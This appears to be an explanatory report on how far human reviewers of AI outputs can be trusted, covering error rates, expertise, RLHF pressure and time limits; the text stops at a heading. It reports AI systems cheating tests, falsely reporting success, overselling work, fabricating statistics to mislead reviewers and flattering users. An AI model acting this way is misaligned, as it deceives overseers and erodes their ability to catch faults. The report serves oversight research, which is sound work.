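# When Human Judgement of AI Outputs Can Be Trusted: Time, Attention, Teams, Evidence and Task Size

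## What does it mean to trust an overseer's judgement?

Human oversight of AI means having people check what AI systems produce or do, and acting on what those people find. An overseer, or reviewer, is a person whose verdict leads someone to accept, reject, correct or reward an AI output.

Very different jobs fit that description. A paid rater picks the better of two chatbot answers, and the developer trains the next version of the model on many thousands of these choices. A software engineer reads a change that an AI agent wrote and either merges it into the product or sends it back. An editor decides whether to publish a machine-written claim, and a radiologist rechecks a brain scan on which software has marked a suspected bleed. Researchers at AI companies read a new model's test results and judge whether it is safe to release.

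Overseers are usually experts in the subject, who can tell whether an output is accurate, or people trained in how AI systems fail, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). Raters in AI research can be much less specialised. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and paid them $15 for a session of about an hour. The tasks included spotting a chatbot's lies and an AI agent's unsafe plans.

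The consequences of a wrong judgement vary too. An engineer can revert a bad merge, and a newspaper can print a correction. A rater's mistake is harder to take back because training builds it into the model. A model rewarded for answers that look good learns to produce answers that look good. A mistake in a safety assessment is worse still. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), discuss estimating the probability that a new AI system is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. In most sciences, later experiments expose a wrong conclusion, but a developer relying on a wrong estimate here could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

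Trusting an overseer's judgement means acting on it without checking the output again. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the overseer is wrong, whether they tend to approve bad outputs or reject good ones, and how much harm those mistakes cause.

### The person and the situation

An engineer might approve a change that contains a security hole because she lacks the skill to recognise it, or because she noticed it and didn't care. Those are problems with her skill or honesty. But she might also be skilled and conscientious, and have had only four minutes to review two thousand lines of code, with a note from the AI assuring her that everything works. An equally good engineer in that situation might well have missed the hole too.

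*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates human factors (knowledge, skill, motivation) from technical ones, such as the interface, and organisational ones, such as the time available and whether people work alone or in teams. The idea is older than AI oversight. Shi and colleagues trace it to cognitive systems engineering, which studies operators and their machines as one system and treats human error as a symptom of that system's design.

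The same researchers accidentally showed that a group's measured accuracy can rise without any rater's judgement improving. They compared raters who had AI help with raters who had none, scoring each group by its most common answer to each question. On one set of factual questions, leftover data from an earlier round had given the unassisted group about seven answers per question, while the assisted groups had about three. The extra answers made the unassisted group look more accurate, enough to reverse the apparent effect of the AI's help, so the researchers removed them.

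The features of the situation that an organisation can set, at least in part, are these:

- the time a reviewer has for each output
- the workload, including how many outputs arrive and how rarely one of them is faulty
- whether the reviewer sees the AI's verdict, its reasoning or its evidence, and at what point
- the number of reviewers, their independence and whether they talk to each other
- access to evidence that did not come from the AI under review
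- the method, such as a checklist or a scoring guide
- the size of the question

Incentives affect every condition on the list. For example, productivity targets that reward quick acceptance can cancel out the benefit of giving overseers plenty of time. Gaube and colleagues name such targets as a threat to oversight.

Personal and situational factors overlap somewhat. Gaube and colleagues set three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, and the reviewer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Availability depends on the situation. Noticing depends on both the reviewer and the situation, since a tired or untrained reviewer misses cues, and so does an alert one when the screen makes them hard to find. Interpretation depends on experience, but clear standards and feedback on past cases help.

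The evidence on human oversight is mixed enough that whether it works in general is probably too broad a question. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors and others in which they relied on the machine and missed them. Training overseers, or showing them how confident the system is, has not consistently helped. Organisations also often appoint human experts to supervise systems they bought to improve on those experts' fallible judgement.

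### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

A reviewer can pass a faulty output or flag a sound one as faulty, so a single accuracy score is not enough to describe their judgement. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. How far the reviewer's verdicts can be trusted also depends on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are faulty before review.

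Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty (a base rate of 2%). The reviewer catches 60% of the faults and raises false alarms on 5% of the sound outputs.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Approved | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The eight faults that pass review make up 0.85% of the 939 approved outputs, down from 2% before review, so the review has removed a little over half of the risk per output. Only 12 of the 61 flagged outputs are faulty, so someone who reads "flagged" as "faulty" will be wrong four times out of five. The flag is still useful for choosing which outputs to send to a second, slower check, because about one in five flagged outputs is faulty, compared with one in fifty of all outputs.

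The general formulas are short. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

- share of approved outputs that are faulty = *b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]
- share of flagged outputs that are faulty = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Overall accuracy would not have shown any of this. The reviewer in the example is right on 943 of 1,000 outputs, or 94.3%, which is lower than the 98% a reviewer would score by approving everything unread.

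If 300 of the 1,000 outputs are faulty, a reviewer with the same rates lets 120 faults through, and 15.3% of the approved outputs are faulty. Flags are right 84% of the time. Base rates this high are plausible. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures from the first half of 2026 showing that, on coding tasks with no possible solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Ordinary work is less extreme, but *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar pattern in which AI systems oversell their work and play down problems mostly on harder and larger tasks. Reviewers also have most to check on those tasks, so the base rate may rise on the same tasks where the detection rate falls.

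The two error rates are also linked. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the reviewer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. A warier reviewer acts on weaker evidence. If that raised the detection rate in the example to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 15%, four faults would pass instead of eight, but there would be 98 more false alarms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a wasted check. Better reviewing conditions would raise detection without adding false alarms.

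The distinction matters in data from Shi and colleagues. Groups of three unassisted raters judged unsafe agent plans correctly 89.7% of the time. With two kinds of AI assistance, the figures were 81.2% and 84.9%, while accuracy on safe plans went up. Assisted raters detected fewer dangers and raised fewer false alarms, which looks at least partly like a shift towards approval. The researchers could not establish that they had assigned raters to the conditions at random, and only 11 people did the unassisted version, so this is weak evidence about what caused the difference. The results are still a good reason to report accuracy on safe and unsafe plans separately rather than as one number.

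An organisation also cannot work out these rates from its approval statistics. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, in the context of training, that users like fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when those qualities make them less sceptical, so approval needs an audit against an independent measure of oversight quality. One such measure uses seeded faults, which are known errors that the organisation slips in among real items. The eight faults that pass in the example may also be the least visible ones, and training on human approval tends to leave those behind, an effect known as optimisation pressure.

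### Tasks that people cannot judge unaided

All of this assumes that a person in decent conditions could tell a faulty output from a sound one, but sometimes nobody can. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of someone trying to grade a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. More time to think would not help that person much.

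Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* describes the general idea as reducing a hard problem to easier ones on which human judgement can be relied upon. For instance, another AI might assist the reviewer, or two AI systems might argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, which is called debate. The Google DeepMind paper sets the ambitious target of a signal as good as one from an overseer who understood all the AI's reasons for its output and could reflect on them without limit.

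How hard a task is to supervise depends partly on how clear its criteria for success are. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so anyone competent can verify success and experts agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and competent people may disagree about the result.

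Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. People correctly recognise a bus in a photograph even though they can't state the rule they used. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a light-carrying aether that did not exist. Crisp tasks can also be hard to judge by reading alone. AISI notes that a judge may be unable to tell from reading code whether it will run. But someone can settle that question by running the code, without relying on anyone's opinion.

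Fuzzy tasks also make the reviewer's reliability hard to measure. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, someone must know which 20 to calculate the reviewer's detection rate. If competent people disagree about which outputs are faulty, the detection rate has no agreed value, and a reviewer who departs from the majority may be right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes with known answers: questions that are easy for an expert and hard for everyone else, and finished research projects whose outcomes the AI has not seen. Both still differ from the judgements that matter most, which have no answer key.

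They also think that choosing and training judges, improving interfaces and structuring deliberation would all improve human judgement, but probably not enough for the hardest tasks, because human judgement has limits that better conditions can't remove. This prediction is plausible, but it leaves open how far current reviewers are from those limits.

### Where the question came from

Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that when developers train AI on human answers, the quality of those answers matters as much as the learning algorithm. They argued that the field was neglecting this quality and that machine-learning researchers had little training in how to study it.

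Irving and Askell gave four reasons why a person's answer may be wrong. People have cognitive and ethical biases. They may lack the necessary knowledge, as a layperson does when judging a case of medical malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more computation than a human brain can do. And sometimes the correct answer depends on the customs of a particular community. For such cases, Irving and Askell used as their standard the answer the person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge to hand and unlimited time to think. Much of the gap between a real reviewer and that ideal depends on the reviewer's situation.

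Irving and Askell proposed starting experiments straight away, with human volunteers in the roles that AI systems would later play. Four of their seven research questions ask how well people judge without training, whether good judges can be identified, whether the ability carries over between subjects, and whether practice improves it. The other three ask which questions people answer well, which rules make arguments easier to judge, and whether teams do better than individuals. An informal trial had already shown them how much the set-up could matter. A lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with a lying expert, and the honest expert had little contact with the judge and never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later trial on another question, the judge could interrupt throughout, and every judge identified the liar. These two anecdotes prove little, and Irving and Askell also announced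 that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to do the work properly.

Irving later moved to AISI, which turned the call into a research agenda on what it terms systematic human error. AISI deliberately starts from a difficult case, in which the model knows more about the task than its human raters do, any AI assistants they have are also weaker than the model, and the raters' judgements still train it. It assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover. AISI wants to find out whether it is better to spend more time on each rating and collect fewer, whether to give confident raters more weight, and whether raters should confer before rating. The agenda also covers how people who audit AI agents can stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine.

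*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) groups the difficulties into five bottlenecks in human supervision. One is that judgement is biased and sensitive to context. A companion workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), gives examples from decades of psychology: an irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer, and people tend to stop searching once they find something good enough. Another bottleneck is that values are plural and contested, which makes it harder to assume, as AISI does, that every output has a true quality. Attention and throughput are also limited, as is counterfactual reasoning, the ability to work out what would have happened otherwise, which a reviewer needs to judge an action against its alternatives.

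The remaining bottleneck in verification is expertise, because people cannot check what they do not understand. Time, workload and presentation directly affect attention and some biases, but changing them helps much less when a reviewer cannot follow the proof.

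## When does expertise produce judgement worth trusting?

When a reviewer cannot follow a proof, hiring a mathematician solves the problem. In some other fields, however, people with long experience judge no better than amateurs, so an organisation that relies on expert reviewers needs to know which kind of field AI review is.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from opposing camps, worked out a general answer in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied professionals, such as fire commanders, who made good decisions very fast. They expected to disagree, but report that they agreed on most points.

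### Valid cues and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein treat expert intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. Experts often can't name the cue. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

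This kind of skill requires an environment with valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person also needs the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A field can have valid cues and still be uncertain. Good poker players, for example, lose plenty of hands, but their skill shows over many games.

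Experience doesn't help where valid cues are missing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term political forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Where cues exist but are weak, simple formulas often outperform experts. "Wicked" environments are worse, because their feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and never washed his hands, so he infected the people he had picked out.

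Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had earlier argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they studied different ones. Sceptics mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, and admirers at fields such as physics. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. These are the task characteristics that he thought separated the two groups:

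| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The material stays the same | The material changes |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about it |
| Problems are fairly predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Tasks are unique |
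| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem splits into parts | The problem does not split |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The table compares whole professions that differ in many ways, so it can't show how much an organisation would gain by changing one of the factors listed. Still, the broad conclusion has held up. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

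Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but reviewers of AI outputs can also check things deliberately, by running a program or opening a source. Still, nobody checks everything, and reviewers largely use intuition to decide which line of code looks odd enough to test. A reviewer with three minutes will rely on it heavily.

### Confidence and years of practice

While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each one and could predict how they would do. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet his feeling of understanding each case stayed as strong as before.

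Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make a person very sure. An AI-written report in which every paragraph supports the conclusion is likely to make its readers confident whether or not the conclusion is true. Confidence is more informative in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. But those professions already meet the conditions for skill. Asking reviewers how sure they are is least informative where those conditions are missing, which is where an organisation most needs to know whether to trust their judgement.

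Years of experience have a similar weakness, because they may have been spent on a different task. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, even found evidence that expertise in performing can make competition judges less accurate. An engineer who has written code for twenty years may therefore have had very little practice at finding faults in code that an AI agent wrote.

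### How an outsider can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson could justifiably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. An AI's overseer is often in the layperson's position, though some of this evidence is much better for overseers than for laypeople and some is much worse.

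Arguments are the riskiest evidence for a layperson to use in judging an expert, because a layperson usually can't check the technical premises or tell how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests judging indirectly, by how experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never answers the rebuttals, the first probably knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can make money from seeming convincing. Training an AI on human approval produces much the same problem, because it directly rewards a convincing manner.

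Agreement helps only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose expert X asserts a claim H, and expert Y then agrees. Under Bayes' rule, Y's agreement should multiply the odds that H is true by

P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false).

If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, provided Y is just as likely to do so when X is wrong. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, an overseer who uses a second copy of the same model to check the first should suspect a ratio close to 1.

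Experts certify each other's competence through credentials, and the nearest equivalent for an AI is test results. These are useful if the tests resemble the work under review and someone other than the developer ran them. Experts' interests can also bias their conclusions. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer-drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Overseers can allow for a developer's financial interest, as they would for a drug company's, but it's harder to allow for whatever a model's training rewarded, because the developer may not fully know what that was.

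Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check the prediction by looking up. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Jurors can rarely look up an expert witness's record, whereas an overseer can give a model a thousand questions with known answers and score it the same day. But the record covers only the kinds of question whose answers eventually come to light, and only the version of the model that was tested. Goldman would extend some trust from proven experts to the people they train, who probably share their methods. That inference looks weaker for a model's successor, since a new round of training can change behaviour in ways nobody intended.

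An organisation can use the same evidence to choose its human reviewers. It can measure their track records directly, and those records should count for more than job titles.

### Three review tasks

Judging code by running it comes closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The task repeats, the analysis is objective, and when the program crashes, the reviewer knows within seconds that something is wrong. Engineers can therefore become expert at judging whether code works. But a test checks only what its writer thought to check. A security hole may do no harm for years, and by then the reviewer who approved it may have moved to another company. So an engineer with this skill may still be a poor judge of whether the code is safe.

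Checking a fact can be just as good, if the reviewer has a source and time to read it. For example, a reviewer can search a document to settle whether it contains a quotation. But reviewers who go by plausibility may not learn of their mistakes. They usually hear that they approved a false claim only if a reader complains, and they may never hear that they rejected a true one. If an employer scores raters by how often they agree with one another, the environment becomes wicked, because raters learn to share each other's mistakes.

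Judgements about research claims meet the conditions least well. Deciding what an experiment implies is often a unique problem on which experts disagree, and the answer may take years. Bowkis and colleagues note that later tests correct bad judgements less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify, than in physics. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, the correction may come only after a dangerous system is in use. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, such as honesty tests, and then judge how far the results apply to real use.

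Experience with human researchers may not help much either. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make "alien mistakes", which do not resemble human ones. In their example, an agent builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Models can also identify who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a model might recognise a test from details that no human reviewer would think to check. These are only examples, and nobody has yet measured how often such errors get past experienced reviewers. Some would be easy to fix once noticed, so reviewers who saw enough of them could presumably learn to look for them.

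*The moderating effects of problem characteristics* argues that experts outperform novices by the widest margin on moderately structured problems, and by the narrowest on problems with very much or very little structure. If this carries over to AI review, expert reviewers would be most worth their cost on tasks such as checking a design for a security flaw. They would add little when the only question is whether a program runs, and perhaps not much when the question is what a whole body of safety research implies.

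### How optimisation pressure damages cues

AI outputs change in response to their reviewers, because developers train models on reviewers' verdicts. In ordinary professions, the cues that experts rely on don't change in this way. For example, an infection's symptoms stay the same after nurses learn to recognise them.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the original model until the reward model scores its outputs highly. This process rewards correctness only to the extent that raters recognise it and the reward model learns to score it highly.

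As a result, the errors people notice disappear first. Suppose reviewers would notice 70 of the 100 errors in a batch of work. Training removes 60 of those 70 and none of the others. Reviewers now notice 10 of the 40 errors that remain, so their detection rate has fallen from 70% to 25%, even though the work has improved and they are as skilled as before.

Training can also give bad work the signs of good work. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers come with a coherent argument, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. An answer with a coherent argument then has a 67% chance of being right. If training raises those shares to 95% and 90%, and half the answers are still correct, that chance falls to 51%. Reviewers who learned to rely on coherent arguments with the earlier model will now trust them far too much. The same can happen with fluent prose, precise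 statistics, long lists of references and anything else that people take as a mark of rigour.

There is evidence that raters reward qualities other than truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in a set of Anthropic's training data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was so flattering it was unreliable.

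### The 2024 experiment on misled reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on reviewers themselves. It compared people's verdicts on a model's outputs before and after RLHF, using models that were small even for 2024.

In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 reviewers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage and three minutes to judge the model's choice. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a hard algorithmic problem. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version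 of the model they were judging.

The reward for the reading task came from a model trained either on human judgements of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available, after a pilot in which reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
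|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

For programming, the detection rate thus fell from about 70% to 52%, counting "unsure" as a rejection. The models' accuracy barely changed, and the reviewers did not put in less effort. In the reading task they used their full three minutes both times, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

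The reviewers' usual cues had stopped working. The untrained model often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which alerted reviewers to the error. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Faulty programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied more on their tests. Some of these programs passed every test the reviewer wrote, whereas the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first one.

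Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that training had cut each passage to its opening, about a tenth of the average passage length. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. So the trained model usually could not find the right answer, and a right answer would have earned no more reward than a wrong one that sounded equally right.

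Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with a newer model and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and there was no sign of the model raising its score at the expense of truth. When they put the shortened texts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but there was still no sign of this behaviour, which suggests the original result was fragile. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. In a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts to the text explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that such cuts are common in practice, and that they withheld the passage on purpose because real raters have no time to check long documents.

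The human results still show that careful, paid reviewers can become much worse at catching errors when the model changes and their own situation does not. They are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or of how large it would be. Chandna and colleagues accept that models in real products have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than paid raters. The experiment also never varied the time limits, so it doesn't show whether longer reviews would have helped. The dispute does suggest that access to evidence matters, because a reward model without access to the passage has little to reward except plausibility. Human raters without access to sources would probably also train a model to sound plausible.

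### Practice on questions with known answers

If AI review lacks feedback, an organisation could supply it by having reviewers judge items with known answers and telling them straight after each verdict whether they were right. This would meet Kahneman and Klein's requirement that people have a chance to learn.

The direct evidence for this is encouraging but thin. Researchers identified the neonatal nurses' cues, confirmed them at a second hospital and built a course to teach them to new nurses. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely, but give no figures for how much it improved detection. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, people rating AI outputs improved with practice. Expert-level questions and finished projects, the two substitutes that Bowkis and colleagues suggest for hard research judgements, could serve as practice material, but both are proposals for future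 work.

Practice can't teach reviewers to spot cues that don't exist, as Kahneman's experience with the officer candidates shows. It would also need constant updating, because a reviewer trained on last year's model has learned to spot that model's errors. If the developer trains the next model on that reviewer's verdicts, those errors are the most likely to disappear. Practice items should therefore come from the current model and from the kind of task the reviewer will face, since expertise in one task often fails to carry over to a similar one.

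For safety research, someone would have to plant the errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an AI agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. But planted mistakes may differ from natural ones. In earlier work, an automated detector that reads a model's internal activity spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on programs from their own RLHF model, whose flaws nobody had planted, and it did little better than guessing. Human reviewers might generalise better than that detector, but nobody has shown that practice on planted errors prepares them for natural ones.

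## How much time does a reviewer need?

A reviewer who has learned to recognise faults still needs time to find them. The reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues used nearly all the time they had, but whether they would have caught more errors with more time depends on why they missed them. Extra time helps a reviewer who ran out halfway through a program, but it does little for one who read the faulty line twice and saw nothing wrong with it.

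### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

Psychologists often explain the tradeoff between speed and accuracy in terms of accumulating evidence. *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* (Zhang and Rowe, 2014) describes an account in which a person collects evidence for each possible answer and commits to one when its evidence reaches a boundary. A lower boundary makes decisions faster but less accurate. Practice makes evidence accumulate faster, which makes decisions both faster and more accurate.

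In a task from *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, 32 rats chose between a left and a right port to get a reward. Lights flashed on both sides, with about three-quarters of the flashes on the rewarded side, and the rats could answer whenever they liked. Most of them did better when they waited longer. Simple probability explains why waiting helps, and why it helps less and less. Someone who went by a single flash would be right 75% of the time. Going by the majority of three flashes would raise that to 84%, five to 90%, seven to 93% and nine to 95%.

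Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, give formulas for a choice between two answers:

- error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2*zs*))
- average decision time = *z* × tanh(*zs*)

Here *s* is the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how much useful information arrives per minute, and *z* is the threshold divided by the strength of the signal. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. For a fairly clear item (*s* = 1) and a murkier one (*s* = 0.25), the formulas give these times:

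| Accuracy | Clear item | Murky item |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 90% | 0.9 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 95% | 1.3 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 99% | 2.3 minutes | 9.0 minutes |

On the murky item, the reviewer goes from guessing to 75% accuracy in the first 1.1 minutes, but needs another 3.7 minutes to go from 95% to 99%. Researchers built the model for quick judgements about lights and pictures, so the exact times don't apply to a code review, but the diminishing returns probably do.

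In these formulas, even a faint signal eventually leads to the right answer. With no signal (*s* = 0), accuracy stays at 50% however long the person looks. A reviewer has no signal when a fault has no feature they can recognise, such as an invented statistic with no source to check it against. Most batches of work contain some faults like this, so accuracy levels off below 100%.

Suppose a reviewer could recognise 70 of the 100 faults in a batch, and each minute spent on an item gives them a one-in-four chance of spotting a recognisable fault they have missed so far. They find 31 faults at two minutes per item, 48 at four, 63 at eight and 69 at sixteen. They will never find more than 70, and optimisation pressure lowers that limit.

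### Easy items and hopeless ones

Masís and colleagues ask the reader to imagine two multiple-choice quizzes that pay for every correct answer. If you know the subject, it's worth spending some time on each question. If you know nothing about it, thinking doesn't help, so it's better to guess quickly and get through more questions. Very easy questions also need little time, because the answer is clear almost at once.

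Their formulas imply that, if a minute passes between questions, a quiz-taker earns the most per minute by thinking for about 2 seconds when the signal is very strong (*s* = 100), 10 seconds when it is moderate (*s* = 5) and 3 seconds when it is weak (*s* = 0.25), and by not thinking at all when there is no signal.

Someone reviewing AI outputs shouldn't guess as people do in a quiz, because a wrong approval, unlike a wrong quiz answer, may do serious harm. But the reviewer should still stop early on an item they have no hope of judging correctly, and either reject it or pass it to someone with better knowledge or evidence.

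Reviewers can find it hard to tell when more time won't help. Masís and colleagues showed eight trained rats new images that were invisible or nearly so. The rats slowed down for the first half of the first session, then sped up until they were answering faster than usual. Another 16 rats saw new images that they could learn to tell apart, and they stayed slow for many sessions. It therefore seems worth looking at an item briefly to find out whether more time will help.

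Working slowly can also improve later performance if it helps the worker learn. In another experiment, seven rats had to answer more slowly than their own average on new images and five had to answer faster. The slow group earned less reward per minute at first, but it learned faster and overtook the fast group about halfway through. Human reviewers may also benefit from struggling with items beyond their current ability, but only if someone tells them the right answer afterwards.

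Longer decisions can be less accurate. Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019), in *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy Differs Between Humans and Rats*, gave people and rats the same task of judging which way dots were moving. The rats were more accurate on trials where they took longer, while the people were less accurate. Nguyen and Reinagel (2022), in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making*, show that the model produces the human pattern if the strength of the evidence varies between trials, since people are then slow mainly when the evidence is weak. So if a review log records twenty minutes on an item, the item may simply have been hard. To measure how time affects accuracy, researchers have to set the time themselves or find a setting where something other than difficulty changes it.

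### Working against the clock

People under time pressure gather less evidence and also require less of it before deciding, according to research reviewed by Whitaker and Cox in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*. In practice, they read less, check fewer cues, and rely on their first impression or on whatever answer is already on the screen.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker judged 24 reviews, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict, which was right exactly half the time. For eight of the reviews, the worker earned $0.50 per correct answer. For another eight, the worker also lost $0.80 per wrong answer. For the remaining eight, the worker earned $0.50 only for a correct answer within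 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen.

Workers rushed when their reviews were timed, finishing in an average of 20 seconds. The limit should hardly have affected them, because they took about 30 seconds per review without a timer. With the timer, their accuracy fell slightly and they relied more on the AI. One worker normally looked for typos and missing punctuation, but went along with the AI's answer on the timed reviews.

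Workers threatened with losing money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy barely changed. People typically get only 55% of these reviews right, so taking more care probably couldn't help much. Hurrying still did some harm, even though extra care gained almost nothing. This was a low-stakes task for people with no special expertise, and experts may cope better with a deadline.

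### Reading speed in radiology and code review

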